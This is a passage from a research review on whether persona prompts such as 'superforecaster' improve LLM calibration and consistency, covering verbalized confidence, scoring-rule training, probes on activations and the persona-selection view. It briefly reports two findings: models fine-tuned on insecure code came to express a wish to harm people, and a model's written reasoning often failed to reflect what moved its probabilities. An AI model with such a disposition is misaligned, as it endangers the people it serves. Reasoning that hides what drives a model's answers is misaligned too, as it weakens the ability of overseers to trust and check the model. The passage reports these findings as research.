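| Xu and colleagues | Race, gender and age | Its own, in the role | Without answering | Low in Llama and Claude, little change in GPT-4o |

The roles differ in kind. "Cautious" describes a manner, and a model can write cautiously while still stating 95% confidence. "Layman" describes a level of knowledge, which directly affects how many physics questions someone will get right. "Well-calibrated superforecaster" falls between the two, since it describes a skill but doesn't indicate how often the model's answers are right.

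The timing of the confidence question probably matters more than any of the roles. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 difficult factual questions with no persona. When asked for an answer and a confidence together, it was 87% confident on average and got 31% right. When asked only how many questions in each batch of ten it could answer, it estimated 25%, which is 62 points lower. It got 36% right when it answered them in a separate prompt.

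It also gave the roles more room to have an effect. On the PhD-level physics questions, GPT-4o's estimate for itself was 58%, compared with about 87% when it gave answers and confidence together. An expert role could raise the 58% by as much as 42 points, but it could raise the 98% in the ChatGPT test by at most 2.

Asking for the estimate separately cut GPT-4o's average calibration error across the nine groups of science questions from 0.232 to 0.132, or by 43%. Xu and colleagues report 58%, apparently because the averages for GPT-4o and Claude were swapped in their table. Because the method gives only one estimate for ten questions, users can't use it to identify which answers to distrust.

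Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, also improved calibration without giving the model a role. In their example, a model gives 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They have the model rate its confidence in several rival answers, then divide its confidence in the original answer by the total. When they combined this with a check on how often the model repeats an answer, calibration error on trivia questions averaged 0.077 lower than with the best alternative they tried.

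All the models in the role tests date from 2023 or 2024. Of the three main models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o was the newest and the least affected by demographic roles, but that is too little evidence to call a trend. No one seems to have run a comparable test of an expert or superforecaster role on a 2026 model. Newer work has concentrated on training. For example, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding a model for accurate probabilities and for declining to answer when its confidence is below a threshold set by the user.

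### Training with a scoring rule

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to state its confidence in answers to trivia questions. The model first answers a question. With that answer held fixed, it then writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability p. A program checks the answer and gives a reward of log(p) if it was right and log(1 − p) if it was wrong. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make the numbers that earn higher rewards more likely.

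If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q log(p) + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q. The rule is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it punishes near-certain mistakes much more heavily. (The researchers keep p slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty would be infinite.)

The table shows the results on the trivia questions and on two sets the model hadn't trained on.

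| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Before | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Trivia | After | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| Medical exams | Before | 50.7% | 0.448 | 0.508 |
| Medical exams | After | 51.6% | 0.115 | 0.665 |
| Common sense | Before | 68.6% | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| Common sense | After | 71.6% | 0.293 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%, as the design intended, while average confidence fell from about 98% to within roughly two points of that figure. A simple correction fitted to earlier answers could have achieved most of that drop, but it couldn't have raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. AUROC rose because the model had learned to give lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong.

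Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the training on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Calibration improved in all of them, though less completely in some. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the error fell from 0.533 to 0.148. They didn't test any larger models.

### Scored practice inside the prompt

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried to get a similar benefit without changing the model's weights. The model plays 50 rounds of a game, answering four-choice questions about common misconceptions and stating a confidence between 25% and 99%. After each round it sees the correct answer and a score based on the logarithm of its confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the figures are 60 and 187.

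The researchers then put the whole record at the start of every later prompt, with a running comparison of accuracy with average confidence, and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". They also asked the model to think step by step. They tested the record and this request separately and together on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini), using trivia, maths and academic questions. The average-confidence column below is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This sum is exact only if the models were overconfident throughout, and is otherwise slightly too high.

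| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 95% | 0.641 |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 91% | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 94% | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 90% | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that their method reduced calibration error by 58%. Reasoning alone lowered the error by 0.145, out of a total reduction of 0.181. As with GPT-3.5, reasoning raised accuracy without changing confidence. The game record lowered confidence by about four points and left accuracy nearly unchanged, which reduced calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04.

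The record didn't reliably help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers added it to step-by-step reasoning, AUROC fell in three of the four models. For o3-mini, the record alone reduced calibration error from 0.101 to 0.080 but reduced AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684.

Fang and colleagues wrongly say that a symmetric scoring rule, which adds or subtracts the same number of points at a given confidence, would also be strictly proper. If a right answer adds s points and a wrong one subtracts s, a model that is right with probability q has an expected score of (2q − 1)s. A model that is right 70% of the time would then do best by always claiming the highest confidence allowed. Honest reporting maximizes the expected score only if a confident wrong answer loses more points than a confident right answer gains.

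### What feedback adds to a role description

Suppose a model gets 70% of its four-choice questions right but states 99% confidence in every answer. Telling it that it is a well-calibrated expert gives it a goal, but no information about how far off it is. The prompt doesn't even make clear whether its confidence should go up or down, since "well-calibrated" might suggest a lower number and "expert" a higher one.

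A single round of the game shows the model whether one answer was right and how many points its confidence gained or lost. Over many rounds, the model averages about −14 points per question, whereas it would have averaged about +19 by writing 70% instead. These results show that its confidence is too high, and comparing its average confidence with its accuracy shows roughly by how much.

Knowing which answers to doubt takes more evidence. With fifty questions, a 70% accuracy rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, and only about 15 answers are wrong, too few to learn much about what wrong answers have in common. Training covers thousands of questions and changes the weights, so it can tie confidence to whatever internal signals distinguish a known fact from a guess. This fits the results. The game record mostly lowered confidence overall, while training also greatly improved AUROC.

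Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Training reduced its calibration error on trivia from 0.277 to 0.026, while the game record alone reduced it from 0.534 to 0.474 across the three kinds of question. The comparison is rough because the questions and prompts differed, but the difference between the two reductions is large. The confident and cautious roles, tested on a different model, differed by only 0.007.

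### From known facts to future events

Confidence can also be separated from accuracy in yes/no forecasts. A forecast of 30% can be read as the answer "no" with 70% confidence. When testing personas, researchers could then report accuracy as how often forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and confidence as how far they were from 50%.

Read this way, the forecasts collected by Schoenegger and colleagues had an average confidence of about 63% with the plain prompt and 67% with the short superforecaster persona. Both figures are far below the ceiling that ChatGPT had reached in the confident and cautious roles, so the lack of a difference between those roles is weak evidence about how a persona affects forecasts.

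Factual questions and forecasts also differ in where the uncertainty comes from. A model that is uncertain about Australia's capital lacks a fact it could have learned, but it may be uncertain about next month's inflation even with all the available evidence. Even a perfect forecaster would often have to give probabilities of 60% or 70% on such questions. Training on trivia teaches a model to recognize gaps in its training, which won't necessarily help it estimate how often events like the one being forecast happen.

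The model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on trivia was much better calibrated on medical exams but no better on common-sense questions. Since the benefits of training didn't carry over even to all factual questions, the model's calibration on forecasts would need a separate test. The same logarithmic reward could score forecasts directly, but outcomes can take months to arrive. Using resolved questions avoids the wait, provided the model hasn't seen the outcomes in its training data.

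## Evidence from consistency tests and internal activations

A good Brier score on one wording of a question doesn't show that a model has a stable estimate, because the score depends only on the probabilities the model gives for that wording. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and the bill passes. The forecast scores 0.09, even if the model would have given a 60% chance that the bill would fail when asked that instead.

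Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 when they asked about the opposite of each event. A forecaster whose two answers add up to 100% gets the same score both ways, because (p − o)² equals ((1 − p) − (1 − o))², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reversing the questions therefore accounts for the whole difference of 0.025, which is as large as the 2024 gap between the general public and superforecasters.

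Researchers have looked for something more stable in a model's answers to related questions and in the numbers it computes internally before it answers.

### How inconsistent probabilities lose money

Suppose a forecaster trades tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and prices each ticket at the probability it gives the event. If it gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, it will pay $1.10 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whoever wins.

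Yuan and colleagues give an example with nested events. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These estimates are inconsistent, since every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Suppose each event has a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. An opponent can buy the one-point ticket from the forecaster for 40 cents and sell the forecaster the five-point ticket for 50. If both tickets pay out or neither does, the opponent keeps the 10-cent difference. If the candidate wins by at least one point but less than five, the opponent makes $1.10.

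The loss is certain before anyone knows the result, so researchers can run these tests on questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the size of the loss as a measure of inconsistency. At fixed prices an opponent could repeat the bet forever, so they assume that each trade moves the price, which caps the profit. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

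V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

When p and q add up to 1, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but V is about 0.057, because a ten-point change alters the odds much more near 0% or 100%.

### How often models break the rules

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. For most models, each check used 500 sets of related questions. They asked every question in a separate query. The table shows how often o1-mini broke five of the rules, and how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the Brier score across forecasters.

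| Rule | o1-mini violations: sites | News | Correlation with Brier score: sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

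The model o1-mini broke the negation rule about as often as it gave different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. The two rates are comparable because the formulas for the checks are equivalent. The word "not" may have little to do with the problem, since almost any rewording seems to change the answer by a similar amount. The model broke the implication rule less often, partly because that rule only requires the implied event to be at least as probable as the event that implies it.

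Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but these figures cover at most 14 forecasters, several of them the same model with a different prompt. With 14 independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. Better models are also likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for inconsistency.

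GPT-5.1 is a much newer model, but its violations were still large. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each original one, then ran GPT-5.1 separately on all of them. The mean squared error for an event and its opposite was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical miss of 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the mean squared error was 0.224, so the total typically missed 100% by 47 points. (Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the median miss was probably smaller.)

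Some of this is random variation between runs. When the researchers averaged ten runs of every question, the squared error fell by 76% for opposites but only by 21% for the larger sets. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the squared error from random noise and leaves systematic error unchanged, which implies that noise caused about 85% of the squared error for opposites and about 24% for the larger sets. A user could get a steadier answer on a single event by asking several times and averaging, but the averaged forecasts for a question with several possible outcomes would still not add up.

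### Consistency without accuracy

A forecaster can pass the negation and rewording checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question, though those answers give no information about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program prompted the model with related questions and replaced its forecasts with the nearest set that no one could bet against for a guaranteed profit. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program enforced. They weren't reliably more consistent on the other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

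Yuan and colleagues had more success with a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they trained to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and then revise the forecasts. The table compares several revision methods. Negative numbers are improvements, and "sum violations" covers both pairs of opposites and larger sets of outcomes.

| Revision | Brier score | Sum violations |
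|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| More extreme forecasts | +1.7% | +28% |

Enforcing consistency alone did little for accuracy, and GPT-5.1 made its forecasts worse when told to reconcile them. Access to the reasoning mattered far more. Removing the penalty for inconsistency did not significantly change the trained model's Brier score. Neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question, which still gave an improvement of 8.9%. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on past outcomes with access to the reasoning.

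### What a persona might do to consistency

Paleka and colleagues began their prompt with "You are an informed and well-calibrated forecaster", and Yuan and colleagues began theirs with "You are a well-calibrated forecaster". Models given this role still produced probabilities that contradicted each other. Neither team ran a control prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether the role reduced or increased these contradictions.

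In the last row of the table, Yuan and colleagues raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 1.73, using no new information, and the violations grew. The short superforecaster persona that Schoenegger and colleagues tested also made forecasts more extreme. Moving forecasts further from 50% can stop them from adding up to 100%. For example, forecasts for three equally likely outcomes add up to 100% when each is 33.3%. A persona that moved each forecast 16% further from 50%, roughly the effect estimated earlier for the short persona, would lower each to 30.7%, for a total of 92%.

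The same change would turn a consistent pair such as 70% and 30% into 73.2% and 26.8%, which still add up to 100%. But if a pair did not add up to 100%, the gap would grow by 16% and its square by 35%. So even before outcomes are known, a consistency test could help distinguish a persona that only exaggerates a model's forecasts from one that improves them.

### Reading a forecast from inside the model

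As a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the weights on examples with known answers and leave the language model unchanged.

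*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The model answers open-ended questions, such as where a rapper's first court hearing will take place, and states the probability that its answer is right. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer would prove correct, and repeated the test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

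| Model | Calibration error: probe | Stated | AUROC: probe | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated probabilities in all three models. In Eternis-Forecaster, the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, but they were too high at the top of the scale. Answers given a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time.

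A correction fitted to old forecasts might fix this without a probe, but Sarfati and colleagues didn't test one on forecasting questions. They tested one on competition maths, using a different model trained to state its confidence, and the corrected stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125, against 0.143 for the probe. The title's claim that forecasters know more than they say has better support in GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher than that of the stated probabilities after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left an advantage of 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

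### Written reasoning as a guide to the forecast

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning, which a persona prompt often adds, shows what the forecast depends on. They removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts, which gave 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. For each, they measured how much the stated probability and the reasoning each changed, beyond the usual variation between runs of the same prompt.

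The two were only weakly related, with a Spearman correlation of 0.215 (a value of 1 would mean their rankings matched exactly). In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

These figures probably understate somewhat how informative the reasoning is. The measure of change was overlap in words and characters, which can miss an important change to a single sentence. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the five-point shifts may have been noise, which we wouldn't expect the reasoning to reflect.

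The probe's output followed the stated probability more closely than the written reasoning did, with a correlation of 0.565, and moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased against the written reasoning because it also includes 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article. The model usually adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. It followed the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% of the questions.

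In a further test, the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning first. Its stated confidence correlated at 0.90 with the confidence it gave after reasoning, and on 67% of questions its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. If other models behave like this, a persona that mainly adds written reasoning may have little effect on their confidence. A persona could still affect the forecast while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything.

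### Whether the probe finds the model's own estimate

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a probe trained on outcomes can find predictive information that the model doesn't use as its own estimate. Suppose a model gets most court-venue questions right and most football questions wrong. Its activations will indicate which kind of question it is answering, and a probe can learn to give high probabilities to court venues and low ones to football. The probe would be well calibrated even if the model never used the topic to estimate its chance of being right, so the probe's calibration doesn't show that the model already had such an estimate.

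Some of the results fit this objection. Probes applied to Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The activations at that point are identical for all ten of the model's answers to a question, so these probes could only detect which questions were easy. Questions were easier when the supplied articles contained the answer. The model got 86% to 94% of those questions right, but only 26% to 33% of the others. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer.

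The probe's output does change with the stated probability, which is some evidence that the forecast depends on what the probe detects. But removing an article makes a question harder as well as changing the model's forecast, so the probe's output and the forecast could change together even without that dependence.

### Alice's opinion and Professor Smith

Researchers can avoid training a probe on outcomes by training it on the negation rule. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Collin Burns and colleagues, gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

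[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages answers near 50%. The hope was that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. For example, a feature could be 1 for questions that mention a banana and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ equals the feature and p⁻ equals one minus the feature, the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the formula are zero.

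The researchers then tested what probes trained without labels detect, mostly using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The model read film reviews, each with an added sentence giving the opinion of a character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, but the researchers chose her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but largely failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the correct labels still predicted this well, so the activations also contained information about the review itself.

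Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs. That explanation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which Alice answered example questions about the topic of a text. Because she disliked capitalism, she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. She gave no opinion on the final text, but when it was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right topic.

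One experiment came close to ablating a persona. The researchers used questions about common misconceptions and added a passage in which a "Professor Smith" is told to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. Some of the probes became more accurate, but they also improved when the researchers removed the professor and kept the instructions, so the instructions may have mattered more than the persona. The pattern was less systematic in the two other models they tested.

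All three models are now old, and none of these tasks involves forecasting, but the difficulty is likely to remain in newer models. A model that can imitate a well-calibrated forecaster may well represent that forecaster's beliefs internally, and those beliefs would also obey the rules of probability. If so, neither consistent answers nor a probe based on consistency could distinguish the character's estimate from the model's own.

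### An experiment that combines personas and probes

None of these four papers gives a model the same forecasting questions with and without a persona and then measures consistency or activations. To measure activations, outside researchers would need a model with public weights, because they can't read the activations of a model like GPT-5.1.

Researchers could ask each question with a plain control prompt, a superforecaster persona, a poor-forecaster persona and a neutral sentence of similar length. They would also ask about the opposite event and about complete sets of outcomes. Running each prompt ten or more times would help separate the persona's effect from noise. The consistency tests can be scored without knowing what happened, so they could use thousands of questions, including the 900 that Paleka and colleagues wrote about events up to 2028.

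Researchers could train a probe on the model's activations for resolved questions under the control prompt, then apply it with fixed weights to new questions under each persona. If a persona raised the stated probability from 70% to 80% while the probe's output stayed the same, the persona would seem to have changed mainly what the model writes. If both changed, the persona might have affected something earlier in the computation. But the persona's extra words could shift the activations enough to make the probe unreliable, so researchers would need to check its accuracy separately under each prompt.

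To address the objection about training on outcomes, researchers could train a second probe to predict the number the model gives under the control prompt. If the probe could still recover that number from the activations while the model wrote a different one in character, the persona might be changing the model's answer without replacing its usual estimate. But the probe might instead be working out the usual number from the wording of the question, which the activations also contain.

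To rule that out, researchers would have to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the stated probability changed accordingly. If it did under the control prompt but not under the persona, the model would be producing the persona's forecast some other way. If it did under both, the two forecasts would share at least part of the same internal source. Whether that source counts as a credence is partly a philosophical question.

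## Whether a persona's probability is the model's own credence

Suppose a model gives an event a 63% chance with a plain prompt and 67% when told to answer as a superforecaster. Someone who wants to know the model's own degree of belief has to pick one of these numbers, look for a better one, or conclude that the model has no such belief. The choice depends partly on what a model does when it adopts a persona.

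### A mixture of authors

Language models learn from text by people who disagree. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting such text well requires inferring what kind of person wrote it, because one author's beliefs are usually consistent even when the texts as a whole contradict each other.

Andreas tested this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that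 type's statements 89% of the time, so it could write like an author with a consistent view of the toy world without having one itself.

As a formula, the idea is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) × p(answer | author, prompt)

The sum runs over all the simulated authors whose text the model might imitate. The first factor is an author's weight given the prompt, and the second is the chance that this author would write the answer. The formula is only the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of dividing possible writers into types. The substantive claim is that models compute something like this sum, as the toy network apparently did.

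Suppose a model answers a question about an event as one of two authors, a cautious one who always writes 55% and a committed one who always writes 75%. If a plain prompt makes it answer as the cautious author 80% of the time and the committed author 20% of the time, its answers average 59%. If a superforecaster persona changes those shares to 30% and 70%, the average rises to 69%, although neither author's estimate has changed and no single answer is 59% or 69%.

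For the persona to do this, the odds on the committed author must rise from 1:4 to 7:3. By Bayes' rule, the committed author's text would have to be about nine times as likely as the cautious author's to be introduced by the persona sentence. That ratio is high for a single sentence, especially since brilliant forecasters also appear in fiction and advertising, where their forecasts need not be accurate.

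At a temperature of zero, which Schoenegger and colleagues used in their first study, a model always writes its most likely next token. In the example, it would answer 55% until the committed author's weight passed one half, then jump to 75%. A persona could therefore change the weights considerably without changing the answer, or change them slightly and move the answer by 20 points.

The writer known as janus popularised a similar view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its previous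 answers, because no object had been fixed. A probability could likewise be undetermined until the model writes it.

### The assistant is also a persona

Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to current chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

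Some of their evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. These models also began to express a desire to harm people, which makes more sense if the training favoured the kind of character who would sabotage someone's code than if it taught only a coding habit. When researchers used the same examples but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader change in character didn't occur, since writing bad code on request is little evidence of the writer's character.

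If Marks and colleagues are right, the answer to a control prompt also comes from a persona, the Assistant, and a test of a superforecaster persona compares the Assistant's usual answer with the one it gives when playing a forecaster. The lack of an assigned role in the control prompt would not make the answer the model's own, because the model's developers had already assigned it the role of the Assistant.

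### The case for an idealised forecaster

There is a good argument that the forecaster persona's answer is closer to the model's own credence than its default answer is. Human authors make mistakes, hedge to avoid blame and prefer round numbers, and a model that predicts them well will reproduce all of this. janus writes that GPT's training made it realistic rather than correct. Training as an assistant may also make the default answer more cautious.

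Andreas gives an example in which a character's opinion differs from the information available to the model. He prompted a version of GPT-3 with a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then added that this was wrong. The model could therefore supply the correct physics even when it gave Pat a mistaken belief.

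A persona prompt might therefore lead the model to give less weight to authors who know less than it does or have reasons to hedge. If the model gave all the weight to a perfectly calibrated expert, it would write the probability that its information supports. That number seems a better candidate for the model's opinion than one distorted by other people's habits. janus quotes a Reddit user who told the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the right answer, but warns that no such prompt is guaranteed to elicit what the model "actually" knows.

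The argument holds only if the model can represent an ideal forecaster, the forecaster has the same information as the model, and the model imitates the forecaster's accuracy as well as the style. The model's own estimate must also be the one its information supports. This last condition does not hold for people. A juror whose evidence supports a 70% chance of guilt may be 90% sure, and reporting 70% would give a better estimate but misreport what the juror believes.

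### Can the model represent such a forecaster?

A model can imitate forecasters less able than itself, but a persona can't give it abilities it lacks. The models in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study on average scored little better than a constant 50% forecast, so they may not have been able to work out what an ideal forecaster would write.

GPT-5.1 is much stronger, and Yuan and colleagues told it that it was a well-calibrated forecaster. Its probabilities for questions with several possible outcomes still didn't add up correctly, even after averaging over repeated runs, so the role didn't make it give the probabilities an ideal forecaster would.

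A model may represent the right author and still not write as that author would. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied whether models act on what the sender of a message wants, such as having a piece of work recognised instead of evaluated. Simple probes could detect this intention in the activations of all six models tested, but three of the six often failed to act on it by default. Forecasting is a different task, but the result shows that one of Andreas's two claims can hold without the other, since a model may infer an author's state of mind without using it to write the text.

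### Does the forecaster know what the model knows?

Pat, who had never seen the demonstration, had less information than the model. In newer chatbots, playing a role seems to restrict the available information much less. Xu and colleagues found that models answered science questions about as accurately when playing a layman as when playing an expert. This supports the argument for the persona, since the model's information apparently stays available in any role. But it counts against a literal reading of the simulated-author view, because a faithful imitation of a layman would get more of the PhD-level physics questions wrong.

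A forecaster with more information than the model causes a less obvious problem. In a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, 70% might resolve yes. A superforecaster with access to news and teammates can split the group into two halves, one in which 90% resolve yes and one in which 50% do. Assigning those probabilities earns the superforecaster a Brier score of 0.17.

A model that imitates this person perfectly, as far as its information allows, also writes 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. But it can't tell which questions belong in which half, so 70% of the events come true whichever number it writes. Its expected score is

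(0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25

when it writes 90%, and the same when it writes 50%. That is no better than answering 50% every time, whereas writing 70% throughout would score 0.21. The model has copied the range of a good forecaster's numbers without the knowledge that justified it. No author in this example is overconfident, yet half of the model's forecasts are.

Averaging many replies to each question would bring the forecast back to 70%. A single reply from a persona could therefore be a worse guide to the model's information than the average of twenty. At a temperature of zero, averaging wouldn't help, because the replies would all be the same.

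### Accuracy or style?

Calibration is hard to learn by imitation because it is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and most documents contain only a few, often written before anyone knew the outcome. A reader can easily see that superforecasters mention base rates and write 23% instead of 25%, but needs hundreds of resolved questions to see that their 23% forecasts come true 23% of the time. Training on text therefore gives a model many examples of how superforecasters write and comparatively little evidence of how accurate they are.

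The experimental results mostly suggest that the model is imitating a forecaster's style. In Schoenegger and colleagues' test, asking for Bayesian reasoning made accuracy worse, and the short persona moved forecasts further from 50% without measurably improving accuracy. If the persona simply removed hedging from a well-informed but overcautious estimate, the forecasts should have become detectably better. The evidence doesn't rule out a small gain from the persona, and the prompt may have been too short to evoke an ideal forecaster.

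### Two forecasts with the same score

Let every forecast with the plain prompt be 13.4 points from 50% and every forecast under the persona be 17.1 points from it, the averages that Schoenegger and colleagues found. The model then gives the outcome it favours a chance of 63.4% or 67.1%. If favoured outcomes occur 65.25% of the time, halfway between the two, the expected Brier scores are

(0.634 − 0.6525)² + 0.6525 × 0.3475 ≈ 0.227

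(0.671 − 0.6525)² + 0.6525 × 0.3475 ≈ 0.227

The two forecasts are exactly equal in accuracy, so no number of questions would reveal a difference. If one of them is the model's credence, we can't tell which from their scores.

A forecast of 65.25% would score 0.0003 better than either. Detecting an advantage that small would take more than 10,000 independent questions. Detecting it would still not make 65.25% the model's credence, because anyone with enough resolved questions could calculate that figure from the outcomes without consulting the model again.

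The example also shows why a score can't determine which of the two numbers expresses the model's belief. If favoured outcomes had come true 70% of the time, the persona would have scored better by about 0.0035. At 60%, the plain prompt would have scored better by about 0.0039. The model would have written the same answers in both cases. What it believed in early December can't depend on how many events happened later that month, although the quality of its forecasts does.

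### Agreement between roles

Another approach is to look for what stays constant when the persona changes. People judge each other's sincerity in a similar way, since a colleague who gives the same estimate to the boss, a rival and a friend probably believes it.

Estimates stayed fairly constant across roles in the simulated panels of economists and security experts. The model may have an underlying estimate that it reports in every role, or it may mostly ignore the biographies it is given. To favour the first explanation, researchers would need evidence that the role changed other parts of the response, such as which risks the model discussed, while the number stayed the same.

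A model's estimates can also stay the same across personas because every persona gets the same question wording. Most of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts misread the same question about ransom payments, and GPT-5.1's estimates changed with the wording. A misreading doesn't rule out that an estimate is the model's own credence, since a real belief can be mistaken. But an estimate that changes with the wording and not with the persona's profession seems to reflect how the model interpreted the question more than what it believes about ransomware.

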